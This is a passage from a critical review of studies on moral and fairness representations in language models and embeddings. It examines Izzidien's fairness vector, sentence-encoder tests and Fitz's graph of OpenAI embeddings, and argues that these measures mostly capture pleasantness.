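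The researchers first looked for the attention heads that produce a moral verdict. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier words. They ran a model on the worse phrase in a pair, replaced one head's output with its output from a run on the better phrase, and measured how far the verdict moved. In each model, they selected the ten heads that seemed most involved in moral verdicts on an older set of pairs, then tested those heads on the new pairs.

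Those heads were not specific to morality. With the word "morally" in the prompt, their share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about manners, prudence, taste and evidence (a ratio of 1.00). Removing them reduced a typical model's preference for the better phrase by about a fifth to a quarter, and the reduction was at least as large for the other norms as for morality. It also reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39% in 400 scenarios written by other researchers.

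Liga and colleagues also found a shared direction. The direction from unacceptable to acceptable in the moral pairs was similar to that in the other pairs, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.94. When they added the direction from the non-moral norms to the hidden state, all 14 models gave more favourable verdicts on everything, including the harvests.

A further set of 58 pairs bears on the rival reading, that models record only valence. In these pairs, something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is being judged, as when someone wins or loses a raffle. Without "morally" in the prompt, the ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect in these pairs as in those about manners and prudence. With the word, their share was about halfway between those for judged conduct and for mere things. So the models largely use the same parts to process bad luck and bad conduct.

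The models do, however, distinguish moral standards from other kinds. When Liga and colleagues asked them to complete phrases with "is a matter of", they chose the right kind of standard, such as morality or manners, 81 to 92% of the time, where chance is 20%. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11%, and other verdicts less or not at all. The models also tended to judge a harm to others, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, more severely than the same harm to oneself. They did so in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and did the reverse in none. These results suggest that the models represent something specifically moral, but that it adds only a little to a general distinction between good and bad.

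The experiment may overstate how much is shared. It mostly measured verdicts by the probability of words such as "good" and "wrong", so some of the heads may help produce such words on any subject. When the models instead chose between two phrases labelled A and B, only about half of them were damaged more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets of heads.

The study also found that many features that seemed to respond to moral content were responding to the word "morally". They were almost as active when "is morally" followed a description of a good harvest as when it followed a description of a moral act, and they were barely active for a moral act without the word.

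In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) reached a similar conclusion from models' mistakes. They took 17 actions, from very bad to very good, and wrote versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People rated morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of only 0.05. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba. When asked to rate grammar from -10 to 10, the model gave -3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop.

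Morality distorted the model's price estimates even more than its grammar judgments. When the researchers mentioned a watch or a clock in the same sentence as a good or bad deed, the model's estimates of its value correlated much more strongly with the morality of the deed (0.73) than with the real price (0.24). When they reversed the moral direction inside the model, the correlation between its estimates and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Morality did not affect commercial models' grammar judgments in this way, but it still affected price estimates in some of them, including GPT-5.4 nano. Cho and colleagues report that the pleasantness of the sentences does not explain the link between morality and price estimates, which is some evidence against valence alone causing the effect.

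Models can also represent a moral verdict separately from the reasons for it. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found two directions at right angles in three instruction-tuned models. One tracked whether the judgement was favourable, and the other tracked the style of moral reasoning.

### What base models already contain

Post-training is probably not the only source of these patterns, because they also appear in base models. Liga and colleagues found the general direction in all seven of their base models. Each attention head's contribution was also similar in a base model and its tuned version, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Cho and colleagues found moral value mixed up with grammar and price in base models too.

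The shared part of the moral directions also appears early. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* followed a small model, OLMo-2 1B, through the start of its training. The average cosine similarity between the six directions rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell slightly to 0.29 by step 36,000.

Post-training changes a model's moral directions, and the changes depend on the developer. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found that post-training made the care direction more distinct in Meta's Llama-3.1 8B but made all five directions less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B.

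Training a model to predict text is therefore enough for it to learn a distinction between good and bad that covers moral acts, which is a large part of the prediction in step 4 of the argument from language. This result doesn't show that the distinction comes from writers' approval of fairness, because much of it applies equally to bad luck, such as a ruined harvest or a lost raffle.

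## Sorting fair verbs from unfair ones with word vectors

The moral directions in language models largely separate good from bad in general. In 2021 Izzidien tried to measure something narrower: whether a verb names a fair or an unfair act. The method uses only eight words and a table of word vectors, and it sorted about 96% of 188 verbs correctly. How much this result reflects fairness depends on where the verbs came from and what else the eight words measure.

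### The golden rule as a definition of fairness

Izzidien defines a fair act as one that people would be willing to accept if somebody did it to them. This is the golden rule, and four short scenarios illustrate it.

1. Tom feels like punching Jeff, realises that he would not want a punch himself, and desists.
2. Tom finds it funny when people call him "four-eyed" for wearing glasses, but Jeff would find it insulting. Tom would not want others to insult him, so he should not use the name.
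3. Hosts in one region give their guests a large hot meal, and hosts in another give them a cup of tea. The tea is unfair only if the other guests get the meal, because nobody wants less than their due.
4. Tom, a police officer, gives Jeff a speeding ticket. Jeff does not want it, but he would not want speeding cars to hurt his children either, so he supports speeding tickets. To be consistent, he has to accept his own as fair. (He could still object to decapitation.)

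The second and fourth scenarios work only because Izzidien redescribes calling somebody "four-eyed" as insulting them, and taking Jeff's money as punishing him under a rule he supports. The golden rule includes no method for choosing a description, and a person who picks the right one has already made much of the moral judgment.

Izzidien and Stillwell (2021) discuss a similar objection in *The Golden Rule as a Heuristic to Measure the Fairness of Texts*. A criminal could ask a judge to follow the golden rule and let him go, since that is what the criminal wants. Izzidien and Stillwell reply that the judge must also consider the rest of society, which does not want criminals set free. The reply is sensible, but it makes fairness depend on the wishes of many people and the reasons for an act, neither of which a single verb conveys.

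### Eight words in place of a question

A table of word vectors cannot answer "Would I wish this for myself?", so Izzidien replaced the question with four pairs of opposites and conceded that they do not fully capture it. The original list included reward and sanction. For the tests, Izzidien swapped these for liberty and prison, which are more common in everyday language, and "sanction" has a double meaning. The fairness vector in the tests was therefore

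F = responsibility − irresponsibility + joy − pain + beneficial − harmful + liberty − prison

The paper's abstract still mentions reward and sanction, but the results are not evidence about either word.

A verb's fairness score is the cosine between its vector v and F. Izzidien counts a positive score as fair and a negative one as unfair. If d1 to d4 are the four difference vectors, the score can also be written as

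score = (|d1| cos(v, d1) + |d2| cos(v, d2) + |d3| cos(v, d3) + |d4| cos(v, d4)) / |F|

It is a weighted sum of the verb's positions on the four scales, with more weight for pairs whose difference vector is longer.

The formula adds the four difference vectors, so a high score on one can outweigh a negative score on another. Suppose the vectors are equally long and a verb scores 0.4 on joy, -0.1 on responsibility and 0 on the other two. The total is positive, so the formula classes a joyful but irresponsible act as fair. This conflicts with Izzidien's comparison of the additions to narrowing the overlap in a Venn diagram, and with the claim that the responsibility pair filters the others, so that joy is praiseworthy only if the act is also responsible.

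### The results

Izzidien took the verbs from *The Moral Choice Machine* (Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues, 2019), where the "Dos" were the verbs closest to pleasant words in Google's word vectors and the "Don'ts" were those closest to unpleasant words. Izzidien treated the Dos as fair and the Don'ts as unfair. A short list had 18 Dos and 16 Don'ts, and the full list had 96 and 92. Most tests used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The last column of the table shows how closely the fairness scores matched those of VADER, a sentiment analyser.

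| Test | Verbs sorted correctly | F1 | Correlation with VADER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list, GloVe | 34 of 34 | 100 | 0.85 |
| Full list, GloVe | 180 of 188 | 95.7 | 0.71 |
| Full list, GloVe, "joyous" instead of "joy" | 183 of 188 | 97 | 0.72 |
| Full list, Google News vectors | 183 of 188 | 97 | 0.66 |

In the first test on the full list, the method correctly classified 89 of the 96 Dos and 91 of the 92 Don'ts. Most of the errors were obscure or playful Dos, such as "preconcert", "schmooze" and "nuzzle", with scores just below zero. The only Don't classified as fair was "destroy". Changing "joy" to "joyous" corrected "destroy" but misclassified "care", a pro-social verb, as unfair. The change raised accuracy from 95.7% to 97%, a difference of three verbs, but Izzidien tested the new wording on the same list, so the 97% was not measured on new data.

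Izzidien also replaced "responsibility" with "dutiful" and with "accountable", and reported an F1 score of 97 for both. However, the published counts for "accountable" are identical to those of the first test and give a score of 95.7. With either score, the result does not depend on the exact word "responsibility".

### Why more pairs helped

On the short list, Izzidien added the pairs one at a time. With only liberty and prison, the method classified "damage" and "disarticulate" (to separate bones at a joint) as fair. With the responsibility pair added, it still classified "damage" as fair. Adding beneficial and harmful made it classify both verbs as unfair. Izzidien had to add joy and pain before the method classified all 34 verbs correctly and scored "murder" worse than "slander" and "contaminate".

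Izzidien concludes that people judge fairness by weighing emotions, material gain and consequences together, and that this is why the vector needs all of them. But accuracy would also rise if all four pairs were imperfect measures of pleasantness. Each pair contrasts a good word with a bad one. Adding the four differences strengthens what they have in common and partly cancels out what is peculiar to each.

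A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the four difference vectors have the same length, each has a cosine of 0.5 with a general direction from bad to good, and they have nothing else in common. The sum of two then has a cosine of 0.63 with that direction, the sum of three 0.71, and the sum of all four 0.76. The combined scale measures pleasantness much better than any of its parts, although combining them adds nothing about fairness.

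Scales of this kind overlap in newer models. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 scales from pairs of opposites in the hidden states of Meta's Llama models. The first three principal components explained more than 33% of the variation between the scales in a large model and more than 45% in a small one, compared with about 9% if the scales had nothing in common. The first component corresponded closely to good versus bad. Moving a word along one scale also changed the model's ratings of it on scales that pointed in similar directions. The study did not use GloVe vectors, but its results make it likely that a sum of good-minus-bad pairs mostly measures good versus bad.

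Izzidien also tried a scale made only of "fair" minus "unfair". It did badly, and its scores had almost no correlation with VADER's (0.047). One possible reason is that "fair" can also mean pale, mediocre or a carnival, while "unfair" has no such meanings. The list of verbs is also a problem, because it includes words like "picnic" and "rot" that have nothing to do with fairness. Even a perfect measure of fairness would have no reason to put those two on opposite sides of zero.

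### Fairness or pleasantness

The ranking of the Don'ts fits the valence reading better than the fairness reading. These are some of the lowest scores in the first test on the full list:

| Verb | Score |
|---|---|
| gangrene | -0.264 |
| torture | -0.253 |
| rape | -0.252 |
| rearrest | -0.221 |
| murder | -0.199 |
| outgas | -0.197 |

"Gangrene", the death of body tissue, has the worst score of all, though it doesn't describe treating anyone unfairly. "Outgas", which means to release trapped gas, scores almost the same as "murder". With "joyous" in the vector, "rape" and "torture" move to the bottom, but "gangrene" still scores worse than "murder".

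The score for "rearrest" conflicts with Izzidien's account of fairness. The fourth scenario was supposed to show that deserved punishment is fair, and rearresting an escaped robber is as deserved as Jeff's speeding ticket. The vector has "prison" on its negative side, so verbs about punishment are likely to score badly whether or not the person deserved it.

Izzidien and Stillwell ran into the same difficulty when they tested the golden rule with ALBERT, a small language model that fills in missing words. ALBERT completed a sentence about whether a man would like to be murdered with "not", which marks murder as unfair. But for "The police arrested the hacker", it filled in that a hacker would "never" wish to be arrested, which marks the arrest as unfair too. Their solution is to ask instead whether a hacker is happy being hacked. ALBERT again fills in "never", but this answer is about the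 hacking, not the arrest. The solution also works only because the word "hacker" identifies the offence, so they could not ask an equivalent question if the police had arrested a dentist.

Izzidien's short sentences have a similar problem. Izzidien scored 18 of them by adding the vectors of their main words, and 15 of the scores matched Izzidien's own judgment.

| Words | Score | Correct, according to Izzidien |
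|---|---|---|
| boy help baby happily | 0.098 | Yes |
| boy kick baby happily | 0.054 | No |
| boy help baby | 0.047 | Yes |
| boy kick baby defence | 0.022 | Yes |
| boy kick baby | -0.006 | Yes |
| boy kick baby away fire | -0.010 | No |
| footballer kick baby | -0.017 | Yes |
| footballer kick footballer | -0.050 | Yes |

A boy happily kicking a baby scores higher than a boy helping one. Adding "happily" raises the score for kicking by 0.059 and the score for helping by 0.051. Replacing "kick" with "help" raises the score by 0.053, so the adverb affects the score about as much as the choice of verb. Kicking a baby away from a fire scores slightly worse than kicking it for no stated reason, although it presumably saves the baby.

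The example with "defence" is more encouraging, because the added word turns an unpleasant act into a fair one. But it is a single example, and the method gives "defence" the same vector whether it refers to a justification or a football tactic. The method also ignores word order, so "the baby kicks the boy" would get the same score as "the boy kicks the baby". Izzidien and colleagues switched to sentence encoders the following year.

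### Why the test is partly circular

A test of a fairness measure needs labels based on judgements of fairness. These labels came from other word vectors. Jentzsch and colleagues say the lists of positive and negative words behind the labels define an unspecific dimension of "pleasure or favour". Izzidien's vector also compares verbs with good and bad words, so a high F1 score may reflect little more than agreement between two measures of pleasantness.

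The two measures even share words. Schramowski and colleagues printed lists that include "joy" as a positive word and "prison" as a negative one, and both are in the fairness vector. The positive list also has "freedom", which is close to "liberty", and the negative list has "agony", which is close to "pain". "Joy" is also one of the Dos. It got the highest score of any verb, 0.383, but Izzidien was comparing it with a vector that contains "joy".

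The verbs were also easy to sort because they came from the two ends of a ranking of about 20,000. If the full list consists of the top and bottom 100, and both the label scores and the fairness scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, a correlation of only 0.5 between the two scores across all 20,000 verbs would be enough to sort about 95% of the list correctly.

The test is only partly circular, because Izzidien's first results came from GloVe vectors, which were trained by a different method on a different corpus, and because the negative and positive lists contain neither "responsibility" nor "irresponsibility". The results therefore show that a contrast between good and bad words carries over from one set of vectors to another, and that it can be found without labelling any verbs by hand. They do not yet establish anything about fairness.

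### Izzidien's replies

Izzidien expected the scores to overlap with sentiment. Fair acts are usually pleasant for the people who receive them, so a fairness measure uncorrelated with sentiment would be suspicious. The correlation was 0.71, well short of the perfect correlation that would mean the vector measured only sentiment.

This reasonably answers the objection that there is any correlation at all, but the gap between 0.71 and 1 need not be due to fairness. VADER uses a dictionary of rated words and scores a single word as 0 if it isn't in its dictionary. Many of the rarer verbs are probably missing. A similar dictionary, AFINN, rated only 43 of the 100 verbs that Jentzsch and colleagues published. Human ratings of pleasantness might therefore match the fairness scores more closely than VADER's do.

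Izzidien also replies that two corpora gave similar results, and takes this as a sign of a universal social bias. But the second corpus was Google News, and Jentzsch and colleagues had used a reduced version of the same vectors to choose the verbs, so this test is the more circular of the two. Two of its five errors were "cause" and "blame", which were labelled as Don'ts but came out fair. "Cause" is a neutral verb with unpleasant neighbours, and blaming somebody is often a fair response to what they did, so both labels are at least as doubtful as the scores.

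A vector that measured only pleasantness should also give similar results on two collections of English text, so agreement between corpora would not show that the vector measures fairness, even if the second corpus were independent. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compared directions from unpleasant to pleasant in several languages and found them highly similar, especially in English and Polish.

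### What a decisive test would need

A better test would include acts for which fairness and pleasantness come apart, as well as events that are neither fair nor unfair.

| Kind of act or event | Examples | Score if the vector measures fairness | Score if it measures pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and fair | thanking a helper, sharing a meal | Positive | Positive |
| Unpleasant but fair | fining a polluter, arresting a robber | Positive | Negative |
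| Pleasant but unfair | throwing a party with stolen money | Negative | Positive |
| Unpleasant and unfair | robbing a pensioner, slandering a colleague | Negative | Negative |
| Pleasant, with nobody to treat fairly | sparkling, sightseeing | Near zero | Positive |
| Unpleasant, with nobody to blame | rotting, getting gangrene | Near zero | Negative |

Most of Izzidien's verbs come from the rows where the fairness and pleasantness readings predict the same sign, or from the last two rows, where the labels follow pleasantness.

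Single verbs may not be enough for such a test, because there are few pleasant words for acts that people condemn. English speakers who disapprove of taking things call it "stealing", and the word soon sounds unpleasant. This gives some support to the argument from language, since disapproval of an act can evidently change the connotations of the word for it. It also means that researchers would need to use phrases for the third row, and a better way to combine words than adding their vectors.

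People would have to rate every act twice, once for fairness and once for pleasantness. Researchers could then compare acts that are equally unpleasant for the person affected but differ in fairness, such as a fine and a theft of the same amount, or a lawful arrest and a kidnapping. They should also include ordinary acts from the middle of the scale and choose the words that define the vector before they see any scores.

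Finally, Izzidien compared the fairness vector's scores with VADER's but did not test how well a simple scale of "pleasant" minus "unpleasant" would sort the same verbs. If that scale did equally well on fines, arrests and parties thrown with stolen money, the other words in the fairness vector would have added nothing.

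## Sorting fair sentences from unfair ones, from 2022 encoders to GPT-3.5

Adding up word vectors ignores word order, so in 2022 Izzidien and colleagues moved from single verbs to whole sentences, using sentence encoders to turn them into vectors. A year later Fitz, one of the co-authors, applied the same approach to embeddings from OpenAI. Both studies found that sentences about fair acts separate well from sentences about unfair ones. But a program could probably have sorted nearly all of the test sentences by pleasantness alone.

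### Five pairs of sentences

Izzidien and colleagues turned each of the five factors from their review of sharing experiments into a pair of opposite sentences.

| Factor | Fair end | Unfair end |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | it was very responsible | it was very irresponsible |
| Emotion | it was joyous | it was sad |
| Public benefit | it was beneficial to society | it was not beneficial to society |
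| Consequences | was free to and rewarded | was sent to prison and punished |
| Personal benefit | it was beneficial | it was harmful |

As in the verb study, the fairness vector is the sum of the difference vectors, and a test sentence counts as fair if its cosine similarity with it is above zero.

The wording involved some guesswork. The responsibility pair contains "very" because Izzidien and colleagues regarded responsibility as the main factor. They added "rewarded" to "free" because "free" can also mean "at no cost". The public-benefit pair differs only by the word "not", which had a weak effect in one of their encoders, where "responsible" was closer to "not responsible" (a cosine of 0.71) than to "irresponsible". Subtracting two similar vectors leaves a short one, so this pair may have contributed less to the sum than the others.

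### Results on 200 sentences

Three men wrote 100 fair and 100 unfair sentences. Three other volunteers, two women and a man, then marked each sentence as fair or unfair without further instructions. Their labels matched the intended ones for all 200 sentences.

Izzidien and colleagues used two encoders that the Darmstadt group had used, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) and Sentence-BERT (SBERT). For comparison, they scored the sentences on a simple scale of "it was fair" minus "it was unfair".

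| Method | Encoder | F1 | Accuracy | Sentences tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was fair" minus "it was unfair" | USE | 55.2 | 63.5% | 200 |
| Fairness vector | USE | 79.8 | 81.5% | 200 |
| Fairness vector | SBERT | 96.9 | 97% | 200 |
| Trained classifier | USE | 86.2 | 86% | 25 to 29 |
| Trained classifier | SBERT | 100 | 100% | 25 to 29 |

With USE, the fairness vector correctly classified 90 of the 100 unfair sentences but only 73 of the fair ones. With SBERT, it correctly classified 99 unfair sentences and 95 fair ones.

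For the trained classifier, Izzidien and colleagues kept each sentence's five scores separate instead of adding up the difference vectors. They used PCA to reduce the scores to the fewest components that explained 95% of the variation. Then they trained a logistic regression on most of the labelled sentences to learn how to weight the components and where to put the cut-off, and tested it on the rest.

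The perfect score with SBERT comes from only 25 to 29 test sentences, based on the reported 1:7 split. A method that is right 97% of the time would get 28 out of 28 right about 43% of the time, so the classifier may be no better than the untrained fairness vector. With USE, the gain from 81.5% to 86% amounts to about one sentence in 28.

### An easy list

The published article by Izzidien and colleagues prints all 200 sentences, and the fair and unfair groups are very different. Fifteen of the fair sentences are about loving or adoring somebody, and eight are about thanking. In 18 of the unfair sentences, somebody kills or murders someone, while only about ten are about wrongs such as bribery, robbery, blackmail or cheating. Although the factors came from experiments on sharing money, no sentence describes anyone dividing or sharing anything.

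No verb appears in both groups, so a program that looked up the verb and ignored the rest of the sentence could get all 200 right. The list therefore doesn't test the main advantage of a sentence encoder. It contains reversed pairs, such as "The man rejected the lady" and "The lady rejected the man", but both sentences in each pair have the same label. The unfair group also has subjects such as "the thief", "the burglar" and "the pervert", which would be enough to identify those sentences as unfair even without the verb.

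The volunteers had to choose between fair and unfair, with no option for neither. The fair group includes "The painter painted the woman" and "The soldier saluted the general", which are pleasant or harmless rather than fair. The unfair group includes "The university housed the students", probably because of a printing error, since three people are unlikely to have independently labelled it unfair. The volunteers' agreement on all 200 labels is good evidence that they could tell nice acts from nasty ones, but few of the sentences left room for disagreement about fairness.

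### One factor at a time

Step 4 of the argument from language predicts that fair acts lie nearer to responsibility than to irresponsibility, and nearer to reward than to punishment. The most direct test is to score sentences with one pair at a time. Izzidien and colleagues did this with USE on 18 fair and 18 unfair sentences. (They describe these 36 as a random selection from the 200, but only five of them are on the printed list.)

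The prediction did badly for responsibility, the factor with the most support from the psychology experiments: 11 of the 18 unfair sentences came out as responsible. It also failed on the scale from punishment to reward, where most of the fair sentences came out on the punishment side.

As with the verbs, Izzidien and colleagues conclude that all the factors are necessary. But adding the scales could also help just because their errors cancel, as in this invented example.

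| Sentence | Responsibility | Reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair act | 0.12 | -0.04 | 0.08 |
| An unfair act | 0.04 | -0.12 | -0.08 |

On each scale, the fair act scores 0.08 higher than the unfair one, but both acts are on the same side of zero. Responsibility scores are too high and reward scores are too low. Adding the two scores cancels these errors, so the sum sorts both acts correctly even though the second scale adds no new information about fairness.

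The reported errors fit this pattern. Those mentioned for responsibility are all unfair sentences that scored too high, and those for reward are fair sentences that scored too low. The wording may be the cause. "Was sent to prison and punished" describes people doing something to somebody, as most of the test sentences do, whereas "was free to and rewarded" is ungrammatical. All the test sentences might therefore lie a little closer to the prison phrase, whatever they describe.

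If this explanation is right, a weaker version of step 4 could still be true. Fair acts may lie closer to reward than unfair acts do, even if fair acts lie closer to punishment than to reward. Comparing the average scores of fair and unfair sentences on each scale would test this, but counting the sentences on either side of zero does not.

The cut-off at zero may also explain part of the poor result for "it was fair" minus "it was unfair". That scale also scored sentences too low, putting 137 of the 200 on the unfair side, so a different cut-off might have narrowed the gap to the fairness vector. But among the 36 sentences, it also gave misinforming a customer a worse score (-0.087) than murdering a boy (-0.024). The lowest-scoring fair sentence was "The man excused the visitor". Izzidien and colleagues suggest that "excused" often appears near descriptions of unfair acts, because fair acts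 don't need excusing. The words "ease" and "exculpate" caused the same problem for word vectors.

### Fair punishment

Izzidien and colleagues use deserved punishment to explain why a fairness measure should differ from a sentiment analyser. In their example, most people would call "The court convicted the criminal" fair, although "convicted" and "criminal" are both negative words.

They report no score for this sentence, and none of the 200 describes a deserved punishment. In the sentences about the law that they labelled fair, officials are lenient or kind: "The judge freed the prisoner" and "The detective welcomed the defendant". The only conviction on the list is "The jury convicted the innocent", which they labelled unfair.

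The fairness vector gave that sentence a score of -0.168, which Izzidien and colleagues present as a success. But this vector, like the one that scored "rearrest" below "murder", has prison on its unfair side, so it might well give every conviction a negative score. Scoring "The jury convicted the guilty" would help test this. If that sentence also scored about -0.17, the apparent success would be due to the inclusion of prison in the vector, not to the vector's ability to detect unfairness.

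An encoder could in principle do better, because it processes "convicted" together with "innocent" or "guilty", but the published results don't show whether it did.

### How much of the score is sentiment

Izzidien and colleagues compared the fairness scores from USE with those of two sentiment analysers. The fairness scores had a correlation of 0.66 with VADER, the dictionary-based program from the verb study, and 0.62 with an analyser based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The researchers argue that the fairness vector must therefore capture something beyond sentiment, and illustrate this with four sentences.

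| Sentence | VADER, from -1 to 1 | RoBERTa's most likely class | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury convicted the innocent | 0.340 | neutral (0.713) | -0.168 |
| The army executed the innocent | 0.340 | negative (0.878) | -0.232 |
| The man scratched the baby | 0 | negative (0.495) | -0.150 |
| The manager helped the bullied | -0.625 | neutral (0.505) | 0.131 |

The fairness vector put all four sentences on the correct side of zero, while VADER put none there. VADER scored the sentences about the jury and the army identically, apparently because "innocent" was the only word in each that was in its lexicon. RoBERTa got two of the four right, and even for the jury sentence it gave "negative" a higher probability (0.188) than "positive" (0.099).

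"The manager helped the bullied" is the best of these examples. It contains an unpleasant word but describes a kind act, and the help evidently affected the encoder's result more than the bullying did. But four examples chosen to show disagreement are weak evidence. Izzidien and colleagues don't report how many of the 200 sentences each analyser sorts correctly, which would be more useful.

The correlations are also less reassuring than they seem, because the fairness scores from USE were inaccurate. The fairness vector misclassified 37 of the 200 sentences, and the published error counts imply a correlation of 0.64 between its classifications and the human labels. The fairness scores correlated roughly as strongly with VADER's sentiment scores. This comparison is rough because the classifications are only yes or no, while the sentiment correlation uses the full range of scores. It would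 be better to correlate sentiment with the scores from SBERT, which were far more accurate.

SBERT also gave the clearest evidence that the five factors overlapped. When Izzidien and colleagues applied PCA to all the sentences' scores on the five factors, the first component accounted for 97% of the variation. It would account for about 20% if the five scores were unrelated and had similar spread. The perfect classifier used enough components to cover 95% of the variation, so with SBERT it must have used only the first, which makes it a cut-off on a single number. With USE, which sorted the sentences less well, the first component accounted for 56% and the next three for 18%, 15% and 8%, so the five scores overlapped less.

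The 97% does not prove that the five scales always measure the same thing. Joy, benefit and reward rise and fall together on a list of embraces and murders, just as weight, height and lifespan would look like a single factor if a biologist measured only mice and elephants. These scores might diverge on a more varied list that included acts such as a painful but necessary operation or an enjoyable fraud.

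Izzidien and colleagues recognise that their factors overlap and suggest separating them mathematically in future work. They propose using the five difference vectors to define a five-dimensional subspace and projecting each sentence onto it, instead of adding the vectors together. This would preserve differences between the factors that are lost in the sum.

But removing the overlap completely might make the scales worse. Kozlowski and colleagues tried this on the 28 scales they built in the first layer of language models. They applied a transformation that removes correlations between directions, and the scales' average correlation with human ratings fell by about a fifth. People's own ratings overlap too: in the survey, the component that ran from bad to good was closely related to the scale from sick to healthy, and words such as "fraud" and "thief" were at its bad end. So some of the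 overlap between fairness and pleasantness in a model may be an accurate copy of how people rate words. (The survey had a scale from undeserving to deserving, which would have been the most relevant one here, but Kozlowski and colleagues had too few pairs of opposites to build it.)

### What the encoders learned from labelled sentences

Step 3 of the argument is that embeddings record which words occur together, but neither encoder learned from co-occurrence alone. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes training USE on web text and on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, in which people labelled pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

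SBERT depends even more on such labels. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) trained an existing BERT model further on 570,000 sentence pairs from the Stanford corpus and 430,000 from a similar one. The model encodes the two sentences of a pair as vectors u and v, then predicts the label from u, v and the absolute difference between their corresponding entries. To recognise contradictions, it has to give contradictory sentences detectably different vectors.

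Co-occurrence alone is bad at separating opposites, and the fairness vector consists entirely of opposites, so training on contradictions should help it. That could explain some of SBERT's high score, although USE had some of the same training and did much worse.

The further training made a large difference to BERT in general. Reimers and Gurevych compared the similarity of sentence vectors with people's ratings of how similar the sentences were. Averaging the outputs of plain BERT gave a mean correlation of 0.55, worse than the 0.61 from averaging GloVe word vectors, while SBERT reached 0.75.

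The labels had nothing to do with morality, so SBERT can't have learned directly from them that killing is wrong. Its associations with approval and disapproval probably still came from ordinary text, and newer studies of base models support this. But the F1 score of 96.9 came from an encoder that had also been trained on about a million human judgements of meaning. Izzidien and colleagues could have estimated how much those judgements contributed by repeating the test with plain BERT.

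Cer and colleagues also found that the attitudes in an encoder can differ from those in word vectors. They ran the association tests of Caliskan and colleagues on USE. The preference for flowers over insects was almost as strong as in GloVe (an effect size of 1.38 against 1.50). But the preference for European American names was much weaker in one version of the test (0.36 against 1.41), and in another the effect size was -0.37, which was not statistically significant, against 1.50 in GloVe. Cer and colleagues attribute such differences to the choice of training data and tasks. So developers' choices partly shape the values in an encoder, even when they have not set out to teach it any.

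### Fitz's graph of OpenAI embeddings

Fitz encoded the 2022 sentences and the same five pairs with what the paper calls the GPT-3.5 language model. Each sentence became a vector of 1,536 numbers. Because people can't visualise that many dimensions, Fitz summarised the vectors as a graph, using a five-step method from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies shape.

1. Project every sentence vector onto the fairness vector, which gives each sentence one fairness score.
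2. Cover the range of scores with overlapping intervals.
3. Take the sentences whose scores fall within an interval and group them into clusters, using all 1,536 numbers. Repeat this for every interval.
4. Draw a dot for each cluster, with a larger dot for a larger cluster.
5. Draw a line between two dots if their clusters share a sentence, which can happen because the intervals overlap.

Fitz then coloured the dots by fairness score. The graph showed a fair region and an unfair region, each with many connections between its dots. Fitz concludes that the embeddings form two "submanifolds", roughly two separate surfaces within the larger space, and that GPT-3.5 developed an understanding of fairness during training.

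It is unclear whether the two regions were completely separate. Fitz states in the main text that no lines connect them, but writes in the graph's caption that they meet at a single cluster of morally ambiguous sentences. He repeated both descriptions in a 2024 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, without adding new tests.

### How much separation the method builds in

Step 1 sorts the sentences by fairness score before the graph exists. A line can connect only clusters from overlapping intervals, so a cluster with very high scores can never connect directly to one with very low scores. The colours also come from the fairness scores, so they must run in order from one end of the graph to the other. The same would happen with any scale, such as sentence length.

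It's easy to produce a complete break between the two halves, though one isn't guaranteed. Suppose eight sentences have scores of -0.4, -0.3, -0.2, -0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the sentences in each interval form one cluster.

| Interval | Range | Scores inside |
|---|---|---|
| A | -0.5 to -0.15 | -0.4, -0.3, -0.2 |
| B | -0.25 to 0.05 | -0.2, -0.1 |
| C | -0.05 to 0.25 | 0.1, 0.2 |
| D | 0.15 to 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |

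A and B share a sentence, and so do C and D, but B and C do not, so the graph splits into two halves. If B instead ran up to 0.15 and C started at -0.15, they would share the sentences at -0.1 and 0.1, and the graph would be in one piece even though the sentences hadn't changed. Fitz doesn't report the number of intervals, their overlap or the clustering method, so readers can't tell how much the split depends on these choices.

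The list also makes a break more likely. It has many acts of affection and violence but few in between, so there may have been almost no sentences with scores near zero to connect the two halves.

Fitz coloured a second copy of the graph by the volunteers' judgements. The five steps as listed don't use these labels, so agreement with them would make the result more than a by-product of the method. If the high-scoring clusters contain the sentences that people called fair, the fairness vector sorts sentences in this embedding too. According to the caption, every sentence in one region was fair and every sentence in the other was unfair. That would be about as good as SBERT's result, but Fitz gives no F1 score or count of errors. One sentence in the paper suggests that several hundred labelled examples helped to produce the vectors for the five factors. If they did, the agreement with the labels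 would be partly circular.

The interesting finding is that the fairness vector, which comes from five pairs of sentences chosen before anyone looked at these embeddings, points in a direction that separates fair sentences from unfair ones. Separate regions alone would not be remarkable, because in a space of 1,536 dimensions some flat boundary can separate almost any 100 of 200 points from the other 100, even if a coin toss decides the labels.

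### Missing controls and an unnamed model

Fitz could have checked the result in several simple ways. A scale of "pleasant" minus "unpleasant", which the verb study also lacked, would be just as useful here. Testing random directions would show how often the method splits this list into two halves anyway. Shuffling the human labels would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

An untrained network would be another useful comparison. Fitz asserts that the separation had only a tiny probability of occurring before training, but did not test this. The colours would run in order even with random vectors, because they come from the projection. Agreement with the human labels should be much weaker without training, though perhaps not absent, since sentences with the same verb might still get similar vectors.

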